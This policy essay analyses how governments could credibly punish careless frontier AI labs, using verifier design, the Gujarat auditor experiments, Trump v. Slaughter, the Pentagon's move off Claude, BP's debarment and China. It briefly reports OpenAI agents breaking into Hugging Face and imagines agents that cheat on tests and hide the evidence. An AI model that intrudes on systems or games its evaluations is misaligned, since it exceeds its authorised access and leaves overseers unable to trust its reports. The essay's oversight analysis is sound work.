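OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. The investigators originally had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice when that wasn't enough. METR published a detailed report in late August. About five weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who made their case in a public letter on October 8.

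Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he received no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

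OpenAI disputes this. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but did not explain what the researchers had shared or with whom.

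Both accounts could be partly right. A researcher can break a real confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator, and a company can enforce such a rule more eagerly when the help embarrasses it. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which happened here. The effect on other employees may be the same either way. The three wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. A colleague who read that Korbak lost his job after talking to METR would probably check with a lawyer before answering METR's next question.

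In the model, such silence lowers d, and the lab can cause it without refusing any of the evaluator's requests. A government contract could reduce the problem by letting employees speak to the verifier without their manager's permission and requiring the verifier to protect trade secrets. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients.

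### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from Gujarat, in western India, where the state required polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system.

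They took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other plants kept hiring auditors as before. For the plants in the experiment:

- the researchers assigned each auditor to a plant at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not pay more for a better result;
- other engineers went back to measure a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes;
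- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

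Putting these figures into the model shows roughly how much they matter. If auditors report only 7 of every 59 violators, d is about 0.12. A careless lab would then expect to lose at most 1.2, less than the 2 it would spend on care, even if the government always withdrew support. Cutting the missed cases by 80 percent would raise d to about 0.82, and p would have to reach only 0.24 to make care worthwhile.

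The same four economists later found that catching more violations is not enough. Another experiment in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), roughly doubled how often the regulator inspected a group of plants. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, and average emissions barely fell. A lab that expects officials to excuse all but the worst failures would have a similar reason to ignore extra inspections.

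Central payment would be the easiest part of the audit reform to apply to AI. Congress could charge every frontier lab a fee and have a public body use the money to hire evaluators. No lab could then reward a friendly evaluator or stop paying a critical one. Governments can easily overlook this safeguard, as the Pentagon's cybersecurity program shows. It requires some contractors to get a certificate from an accredited private assessor, but the contractor chooses and pays the assessor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

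Random assignment would do less. It worked in Gujarat because there were many auditors and hundreds of plants. With about five labs and only a few capable evaluators, each lab would soon know every evaluator, and the evaluators might want jobs at the labs. A two-year ban on taking such jobs would help, but it would also discourage some of the best people from becoming evaluators.

Repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. Two engineers who put a probe in the same chimney should get similar numbers, but Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, agrees with Khan in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled way to measure loss of control. Companies publish scores on safety tests, but their training may just have taught the models to pass. Cotra also thinks the labs' claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks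 the most urgent job for outsiders is to produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, sees similar problems. According to EconoTimes, she said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Testing the model alone may also miss what it can do with better surrounding software.

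Unreliable tests weaken the threat because they catch careful labs too. If f is the chance that a verifier wrongly reports a careful lab, the lab takes care only if

p × (d − f) × S ≥ c.

If a verifier catches 80% of careless labs (d = 0.8) and wrongly accuses 20% of careful ones (f = 0.2), p must be at least 0.33. If it wrongly accuses 40% of careful labs, p must be at least 0.5. For a verifier that catches only half of careless labs but never accuses a careful one, p only has to reach 0.4. A verifier that reports every worrying sign as a violation could therefore do more harm than one that misses half of careless labs.

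For simpler duties, such as reporting an incident on time, keeping promised logs or running a required test before release, rechecks would work much as they did in Gujarat. Judgments about how dangerous a model is could go into a separate public report, which would inform officials without triggering an automatic penalty.

### A federal verifier the president can't fire

For 90 years, Congress's standard way to distance an agency from the White House was to put several commissioners in charge and let the president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court ended this arrangement for most agencies on June 29, 2026.

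The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. Trump fired her and a colleague in March 2025, writing that their continued service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities," as NOTUS' *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* reports. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, none of which Trump had alleged. The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that this limit violated the separation of powers. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld the same limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

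Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and so must answer to the president. A new AI safety commission that could fine labs or suspend their contracts would almost certainly fall under the same rule. A president who wanted to keep supporting a lab could fire commissioners until the remaining ones agreed. The FTC's own investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic now depends on officials whom Trump can dismiss for any reason.

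Roberts left some exceptions. He wrote that not every office Congress creates has executive power, citing the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Separately, the Court found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a chance to argue her case before Trump fired her, but the National Constitution Center describes that ruling as narrow. A body that inspects companies and enforces safety rules looks much more like the FTC than a central bank.

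Congress could instead create its own verifier. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" so long as it does not force them on the president (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). The GAO already works this way, and the president cannot fire its head, the comptroller general. Congress could fund the GAO or a similar office to hire AI evaluators, and could require any lab with a federal contract to open its safety records to them.

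The Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* limits what such an office could do. Under a 1985 deficit law, the comptroller general calculated spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Court struck down that arrangement because Congress could remove the comptroller general and so could not give him the power to execute a law. A statute that automatically cut off a lab whenever the GAO reported a violation would risk being struck down for the same reason. The GAO could investigate and publish its results, but someone who answers to the president would probably have to make the finding that cuts off funding.

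The president cannot dismiss the staff of a private verifier such as METR. But courts expect a government agency to keep the final say when private bodies help to administer federal law. That agency could drop a critical verifier from its approved list or accept a certificate from a more lenient one. State governments could appoint verifiers whom the president does not control, unless Congress overrode the state laws, as the labs have asked it to do.

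Requiring the president to explain a dismissal offers weaker protection. Federal law required presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Who learns of a finding first may matter more than the verifier's job security. If CAISI reports to the commerce secretary first, the secretary can delay the report or replace its author. Suppose the law instead required the GAO's evaluators to work in the lab alongside CAISI's and to publish their own account of an incident within 30 days. The agency that uses the lab would have another 30 days to certify whether the incident broke the contract. The president could still fire an official who was about to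 certify a violation, but voters and rival labs would already have read the evidence.

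## Can withdrawal be made cheap enough to carry out?

Published proof of a lab's carelessness may embarrass officials, but they can still decide that the country would lose too much without the lab. In the earlier model, officials gained 7 and lost 16 by withdrawing support. They could narrow that gap by preparing other suppliers, by withdrawing only part of the support, or by penalizing the lab's owners while leaving its models running.

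### Contracts with rivals are not enough

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier labs, which nominally gave it three substitutes for each. But when it threatened Anthropic seven months later, Claude was still the only frontier model on its classified networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, recalled the Pentagon's leaders realizing how much they depended on one software provider "without another alternative" (Fortune, 2026). The other labs could do unclassified work but could not yet take over Claude's intelligence analysis.

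One reason was that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud program, a defense official told Defense One. Google ran its models on its own cloud and chips, OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, and xAI had partnered with Oracle.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to bring eight more companies onto its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). It said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock," meaning dependence on a supplier that is hard to leave.

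But only some of the eight suppliers could replace a frontier lab. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are the only ones among the main American frontier labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mostly provide the computing infrastructure that models run on. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all eight already had permission to operate on the secret and top-secret networks. Outsiders also can't tell what safety duties the new suppliers accepted. In July, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) said the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in its AI contracts.

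### What switching takes

Installing a different model takes less time than almost every other step of withdrawal. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that it takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, called it simple.

A new model first needs security approval. Newer suppliers said this took under three months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, down from 18 months or more, according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. So much of the delay must have come from the Pentagon's own procedures, which officials could speed up when they needed to. They may also have checked the newer suppliers less thoroughly.

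The model then needs suitable chips on the classified network. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May 2026 that the CIA and NSA were struggling to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT because their classified clouds didn't have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*, Google was negotiating to install more graphics processors in classified facilities, along with its own chips for the first time.

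Software built around the old model may need rebuilding and retesting too. Palantir's Maven, a system for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets, used prompts and automated workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Joe Saunders, who runs the defense contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

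Finally, staff have to learn the new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in the hope that Anthropic and the government would settle. Doubts about a threat can therefore make carrying it out more damaging to the agency, because staff who expect their bosses to back down won't prepare for the change.

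The Pentagon managed the switch anyway. In September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October (BBC News Mundo, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*), more than a month after its deadline (Qué!, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*). The switch took a little over seven months, longer than the most hopeful forecasts but much less than Saunders's estimate.

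It is harder to say how much the military lost. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but he had a strong incentive to call the change a success. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes using Claude at home. That official mainly blamed the Pentagon's platform for lacking features, such as the ability to build agents, so a different supplier would not necessarily have helped.

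In the model's terms, the delay gave officials time to raise s by preparing substitutes. They had few in place when they announced the ban and many more when it took full effect. So a government can threaten to withdraw support in six months even if withdrawing it tomorrow would do too much harm. But a phase-out also gives the lab time to produce something new that agencies need, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

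### SpaceX was harder to replace

The administration also threatened Elon Musk's companies. On June 5, 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump suggested ending their federal contracts, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*. Reuters' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say* reports that SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts and that the White House ordered agencies to examine them.

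Four days later, an official at the General Services Administration asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" listing each SpaceX contract's value and whether another company could do the work. White House and Pentagon officials concluded that most of the contracts were vital, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) linked the outcome to SpaceX's dominance in rocket launches and satellite internet.

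Musk could also hurt the government in return. A letter from Warren to Secretary of State Marco Rubio cites Musk's threat to ground the spacecraft that takes astronauts and cargo to the International Space Station. NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to carry its crews, whereas Claude's users could switch to other chatbots, even if they liked them less.

Trump was angry with both companies, so anger alone cannot explain why he cut off only one. A better explanation is that the company he cut off was easier to replace. However, the evidence about SpaceX comes from unnamed officials, and Trump may also have wanted to make peace with a powerful donor.

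The scorecards are worth copying. An agency could fill one in for every AI contract each year, before any dispute, and use it to decide which substitutes to prepare. The officials who ran the SpaceX review did not propose this; it is an inference from their review. The agency would probably want to keep the results secret, since a lab that saw them would learn which of its contracts were safe from cancellation.

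SpaceX's purchase of xAI makes such planning more important. Washington could now threaten SpaceX's launch contracts too, but it also has more to lose if a dispute over Grok spreads to rockets. Officials could make a threat against xAI more believable by promising in advance to limit it to AI contracts.

### BP lost its new contracts

The government suspended one of its largest suppliers after a disaster. On November 28, 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred the oil company BP from new federal contracts, two and a half years after the explosion on its *Deepwater Horizon* rig killed 11 people. BP was then the military's main fuel supplier, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

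The suspension left BP's existing contracts in force, including more than $2 billion of work for the Pentagon, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA Bars BP from Bidding on Government Contracts*. But the Pentagon let several expire. Salant and Miller (2014), in *BP Is Biggest Loser Among U.S. Government Contractors*, calculate that BP's net federal awards fell from $2.51 billion in fiscal 2012 to negative $654 million the next year, because agencies withdrew far more in planned orders than they added. Other fuel companies took over much of the work.

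The military kept buying fuel from BP where it had no other supplier. Nine days after the suspension, the Defense Logistics Agency authorized purchases at airports where BP was the only provider. In 2013 its energy office, DLA Energy, sought permission for a new three-year contract worth about $17.4 million at an airport in Romania, where BP was the only bidder. Buying the fuel without a contract would have cost 25 cents more per gallon and made the supply less certain, according to DLA Energy's *Compelling Reasons Determination Request*.

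These exceptions covered particular airports, so officials could keep part of BP's business and drop the rest. The EPA also had less reason than the Pentagon to protect BP. Officials could similarly bar an AI lab from new contracts but let an agency keep buying a specific service, such as finding flaws in hospital software, if the agency showed that no other lab could provide it. The federal rules on suspending contractors apply beyond the oil industry, so officials could try this without a new law, though the lab could challenge them in court.

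BP could return by changing its behavior. In March 2014 it signed EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014), which set out roles for an independent auditor, who would check its compliance, and for the ethics and process-safety monitors it had accepted in a criminal plea. The agreement was to last five years, according to The National Law Review's *Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to Lift Suspension and Debarment of BP* (2014). PBS's *BP wins two dozen oil bids after EPA lifts ban* (2014) reported that within days BP won 24 oil tracts with bids totaling $41.6 million. BP may have worried more about losing access to such leases than about losing military fuel sales, since its chief executive had said drilling in the Gulf of Mexico would be central to its business for decades.

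The case is encouraging, but fuel is easier to replace than a frontier model. The EPA also acted only after prosecutors had filed criminal charges. If officials waited that long to act against a lab that improves its models every few months, the lab could be very different by then.

### Taking away part of the support

A government could apply the same idea to all of a lab's support, first canceling the parts that other suppliers could most easily replace. The cuts would do the country little harm at first but a great deal by the end.

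In the model, suppose that withdrawing a fraction f of support gains officials 7f and costs them 16f². Withdrawing everything still gains 7 and costs 16. But the most replaceable tenth costs only 0.16 to withdraw, while the last tenth costs 3.04. If officials have to choose between a given cut and doing nothing, they will make the cut when

7f ≥ 16f²,

so f can be as high as 7/16, or about 0.44. A careless lab has a 50 percent chance of losing 10f. If it is certain that officials will act on proof, it takes care when

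0.5 × 10f ≥ 2,

so f has to be at least 0.4. A threat to withdraw between 40 and 44 percent of the lab's support would therefore work, even though a threat to withdraw all of it would fail.

That range is less than four percentage points wide. Even at the top of the range, the lab must believe the chance of a cut is at least 91 percent. A small error in anyone's estimates could make the threat fail.

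Officials also have a reason to choose a smaller cut than the one they threatened. Their net gain is greatest at a cut of about 22 percent, but a careless lab would then lose only 1.1 on average, about half of what it saves by skipping precautions. The threat therefore works only if something holds officials to the larger cut. Cutting 40 percent would leave them about 0.53 worse off than cutting 22 percent, so a law that imposed an override cost of that size would be enough. Forcing a full withdrawal would require an override cost of 9.

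Better proof and more substitutes widen the range from opposite ends.

| Case | Smallest cut that deters the lab | Largest cut officials would make | Cut officials would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 44% | 22% |
| Better proof (d = 0.8) | 25% | 44% | 22% |
| More substitutes (s = 0.4) | 40% | 58% | 29% |
| Both | 25% | 58% | 29% |

With both improvements, the cut that officials would choose on their own is large enough to deter the lab, so they would not need a law to make them follow through.

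The result depends on the invented cost formula. If every part of the lab's work were equally hard to replace, each cut would cost 16f, more than the 7f that officials gained, so no partial threat would work either. BP's case suggests that some parts of a supplier's business are much easier to replace than others, and the same seems true of AI. Several labs can write routine reports for an agency, while only one may be able to find a particular kind of software flaw.

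### Penalties that leave the models running

Officials can also try to make the lab lose something that the country keeps. Government help with compute may be the easiest support to move to another lab. It could include a federal building site, a loan guarantee or an early place in the queue for chips. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes how a government could steer chips and power to labs that cooperate with it. The essay is about obedience in general, so using the method to reward safety is an inference.

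Suppose that a federal site adds 3 to the national lead when a careless lab uses it and 2.5 when a safer competitor does. Reassigning the site reduces that lead by 0.5, while the careless lab loses the whole site and faces a stronger competitor. The competitor must be able to use the equipment, however. jhallard thinks a lab would immediately know how to add new graphics processors, but a lab that trains on Google's or Amazon's own chips might need months to adapt. Officials would therefore find it easier to reassign a site before anyone installs the chips. They would also need a fair way to tell which lab was safer, because without one they could use the policy to reward their friends.

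The government could also pay support in stages. Schelling argued that a donor's threat to cut aid slightly is more believable than a threat to end it, though applying this to labs is again an inference. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements already suit this approach, because most of their value depends on options that officials can choose not to exercise. Each option could require a new safety check, so that support would stop unless someone approved the next stage.

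In the model, officials would withhold a fifth of the support because they would gain 1.4 and lose 0.64. They would not make a second permanent cut of the same size, because they would gain another 1.4 but lose 1.92. A lab that had already lost one installment would therefore have little more to fear. The government could avoid this by letting the lab earn the installment back, so that it again had something to lose. The government should also hold the final payment until after the last check, because a lab that has received all its money has no reason to worry about the next stage.

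A lab could instead post a deposit that it would forfeit for breaking a specific safety duty. None of the works on AI discussed here proposes this, but American coal companies already post bonds that regulators can use to restore mined land if the companies don't. A deposit resembles a fine, except that the lab pays in advance and must sue to get the money back. The government loses no technology when it keeps the deposit, so K is close to zero.

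The deposit has to be large enough to matter to a company with Anthropic's resources, but a deposit that large could keep smaller developers out of the market. An insurer could post it for them and would then have its own reason to inspect their work. If the agency that judged the lab also kept the forfeited money, it might be tempted to find violations, so the money would be better spent on a fund for victims. Without other penalties, a deposit also can't deter a lab from risking a disaster that would do much more damage than the deposit could cover.

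Lastly, officials could require every major lab to prepare for its own closure. Since 2010, US law has required the largest banks to write plans for an orderly failure. Extending this idea to labs is also this report's inference, but a lab's plan could name the companies able to run its models, give the government the right to keep using installed copies, and allow a new owner to take over its data-center leases. Keeping installed copies running may be technically easy on military networks, since Anthropic apparently cannot switch off the copies there.

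But a copy of a model soon loses its value. jhallard expects a system obtained this way to fall behind the best commercial models within a quarter, and perhaps to fall behind what skilled hobbyists can run within a year. The plan would therefore give agencies time to find another supplier, but it could not preserve the lab's place at the frontier unless the government also kept the people who build the models.

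### Turning a lab into a public institution

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the government to keep both the people and the products of failed AI companies. Their August 2026 proposal, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would split each company in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, while local or regional bodies would run its data centers like water or electricity utilities. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

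The proposal is for companies that fail in the market. Using it after a safety failure is an inference, but it would be attractive because shareholders could lose everything while hospitals and soldiers kept their software. A public shareholding, by contrast, would give the government a reason to protect the share price.

The plan's weakest point is pay. Schneier and Sanders would put researchers on civil-service salaries and let anyone who objected leave. jhallard gives several reasons to think that the most valuable people would:

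- Much of what makes a lab successful is unwritten knowledge, so the government can seize its computers and files but not its researchers' judgment.
- California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.
- Many of the leading researchers are already rich, and they choose employers partly for their mission and colleagues.
- New managers can't force people to stay, let alone to put in 80-hour weeks.

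The damage could grow as remaining staff took over unfamiliar systems, customers left, and investors lost interest. Money or orders alone can't create a team that works well. jhallard points to Meta, which hired top researchers with huge pay packages but had not regained its place among the leading American labs.

In the essay's imagined takeover, senior safety researchers leave first, which would undermine a policy meant to make the lab safer. But in that scenario, the government forces the lab to remove safeguards. Safety researchers might stay, or even return, if the new managers instead gave them more authority, and a lab's mission might matter more to them than its pay.

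The country would also lose less than the lab, because researchers who quit a seized Anthropic could join Google or OpenAI and take much of their knowledge with them. The country would lose the most if they moved abroad or stopped working on frontier AI.

Appointing outside managers would be less drastic than taking ownership. jhallard describes a government that drives down a lab's value, then rescues it in return for board seats and replaces the chief executive. BP's monitors are a gentler precedent because the company kept its own managers. A court or agency could put similar monitors inside a careless lab and let them stop a dangerous training run. The power to stop a run is an inference, since it goes further than BP's agreement. Most of the staff would keep the same jobs with the same employer.

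Automation may make all these takeovers easier. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The second lab would resemble a defense contractor, and the government has long experience managing those. If labs automate quickly, the government could credibly threaten to replace a lab's leaders only a few years after a threat to seize the company would have been reckless.

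### Would more substitutes make AI more dangerous?

The main objection to relying on substitutes is that a closer race among several strong labs could push them to cut corners. jhallard also warns that labs competing for official favor may change their safety norms to please the administration.

The Pentagon's recent work adds less to this danger than it might seem to. It mostly brought existing companies onto classified networks, and federal contracts are small compared with the commercial market that already drives the race. Many substitutes also don't need to be frontier models. jhallard notes that some military uses depend more on reliability than on having the newest model. An agency could keep last year's model from another lab installed and tested, and switch to it once a year for practice. This would raise s without funding a more powerful system, but it wouldn't help with tasks that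 only the newest model can do.

Substitutes are less useful if they share the fault of the lab they would replace. Suppose officials want to drop a lab because its agents cheat on tests and hide the evidence, but every competitor trains its agents in much the same way. In the model, if the competitors carry half the same risk, the harm that officials avert by switching falls from 4 to 2, and their total gain falls from 7 to 5. Officials lose 6 by withdrawing support when 70 percent of the work is replaceable, so they would drop the lab if its competitors were safe but keep it if the competitors carry half the risk.

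The Pentagon faced a mild version of this problem when it left Anthropic over the company's conditions and found that other suppliers had conditions too. OpenAI, the first replacement, later added a limit on surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the department understands that limit to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans. Google reportedly sought tight controls on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its negotiations.

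Even when the labs share a technical fault, a threat against one lab can still work if the penalty depends on conduct that differs between them. For example, one lab may report a break-in within a day while another takes three months. But if every lab's agents are unsafe for a task, moving the contract to another lab won't help, and the government needs a rule for the whole industry. Agencies would find such a rule easier to accept if they kept enough trained staff to do their most important work without AI.

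## Does China face the same problem, and would an agreement help?

If Washington slowed all its labs with a common rule, officials would ask whether Chinese labs were slowing too. The answer depends partly on whether Beijing can restrain its companies. It has punished technology firms much more harshly than Washington has, but mostly before AI became central to its rivalry with the United States.

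### Ant and Didi

On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Ten days later the Shanghai stock exchange halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, a record at the time. Regulators then made Ant restructure, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power.

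Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York on June 30, 2021. Within days the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review, stopped Didi from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the next month the regulator fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws.

The state could tolerate the effects of these penalties because the services kept running. People still paid with Ant's Alipay, and Didi's existing users still booked rides, so owners and investors bore most of the loss. Both companies also had domestic competitors. In terms of the earlier model, the withdrawal cost K was low.

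The wider campaign against technology firms hurt China more, and the leadership backed away from it as the economy weakened. In April 2022 the Politburo promised to support internet platforms. Didi began registering new users again in January 2023. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met a group of entrepreneurs that included Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI lab DeepSeek. That spring China passed a law to promote private business.

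The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that such swings are typical of Chinese regulation. Agencies tolerate a fast-growing industry for years, crack down hard once the top leadership signals displeasure, and ease off when the damage becomes obvious. A company regulated this way has good reason to fear defying the leadership but less reason to be careful, because punishment and leniency both depend largely on politics and the state of the economy.

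### What Beijing could withhold from its AI labs

Chinese AI labs depend on the state for permission as well as support. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering most chatbots to the public, so regulators can stop a product before its launch. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists other ways the state can influence labs, including cybersecurity reviews, data rules, government purchases, partnerships with state-owned companies and the allocation of compute. China's current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing services and to evaluate models. State-owned companies are also under pressure to invest more in compute, which Beijing could steer toward labs it favors.

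There seems to be no public case of Beijing withdrawing support from a leading AI lab over a safety failure, so there are two plausible readings of what it would do.

Beijing can punish a lab more easily than Washington can because it faces fewer legal limits. A Chinese court is unlikely to protect a lab from the government the way Judge Rita Lin protected Anthropic. The leadership can also overrule a ministry that wants to protect its favorite supplier, so one reluctant official is less likely to block a penalty.

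On the second reading, the rivalry with the United States restrains Beijing too. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could drive away a lab's best researchers and slow its work, so the lab could fall behind even with plenty of state-owned chips. According to the essay, Beijing would probably consider harsher measures mainly in exceptional circumstances, such as a war over Taiwan, a serious safety or political incident, or an indispensable lab resisting state guidance. Even then, the essay suggests, officials would start with tighter licensing and direct instructions.

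Weak courts aren't enough to make Beijing's threat credible, because they don't reduce K and they leave Beijing as free to forgive a lab as to punish it. In Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, the government had every legal power it needed, but its threat failed because nothing committed it to following its plan.

China's real advantage may be the number of labs that could replace one it punishes. The Cairo Review describes intense competition among labs in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. Many of them publish their models' weights, so another company could keep running a punished lab's latest model. The essay finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the military. If they aren't, Chinese commanders would have less to lose from a cut-off than the Pentagon had. Beijing can therefore probably threaten a single lab more credibly than Washington can. A threat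 to slow all its labs at once would be much less believable if American labs kept going.

### How far ahead is the United States?

How much officials value a lab's contribution to the national lead (L in the model) depends on how large they think the lead is and how long it would take to lose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In Abiri's figures, cited earlier, the performance gap had shrunk to two percent. Both can be true because a model can come out months later and still score almost as well.

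The lead in chips looks longer. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese chips were "probably many years behind," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He noted that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy under license, and took this as a sign that China was trying to build its own. He was defending the administration's policy, so he had a reason to sound confident. That week the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

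Cutting off the lab with the best model could end America's lead over China if the lead depends mainly on that model. If it depends mainly on American companies having better chips, the lead would survive, because other American labs could use the same chips. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic was arguing for stricter export controls, but if it is right, its own contribution to the lead is smaller than its revenue and its models' test scores suggest.

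Officials haven't drawn that conclusion in public. In the same November interview, Bessent said American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. When Trump and Xi agreed on an AI alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

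### What a mutual limit would change

In the model's starting case, with L at 20 and substitutes for a fifth of the lab's work, officials lose 16 and gain 7 by withdrawing support. If L fell to 8, K would be

(1 − 0.2) × 8 = 6.4,

and officials would withdraw support from a careless lab without any new law, verifier or supplier.

An agreement with China could lower L. If both countries promised not to train models above a certain size for a year, an American agency that dropped a lab would still have to find another supplier, but China couldn't use the interruption to pull ahead. The lab's next model would also matter less to the race, because the lab couldn't build it yet.

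This works only if American officials believe that China is keeping its promise. Suppose that L is 8 if China complies and stays at 20 if it cheats, and call the chance of compliance q. On average, L is then

8q + 20(1 − q) = 20 − 12q.

At s = 0.2, officials would withdraw support only if this average were 8.75 or less, so q would have to be almost 94 percent. No official is likely to be that sure of an agreement nobody can check. With more substitutes, officials could be less sure of the agreement and still withdraw support.

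| Share of the lab's work that substitutes could take over | Highest L at which officials would act | Confidence in China's compliance they would need |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.75 | 94% |
| 40% | 11.7 | 69% |
| 50% | 14 | 50% |
| 65% | 20 | None |

These figures may be too favorable to an agreement, because secret cheating could be worse for the United States than having no agreement. If such cheating raised L to 26, the confidence needed in the first row would rise to about 96 percent.

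A limit might also make the leading American lab easier to replace, because its domestic competitors could catch up while it waited at the limit. If L fell only to 11 but substitutes could do 40 percent of the lab's work, K would be 6.6, which is still low enough.

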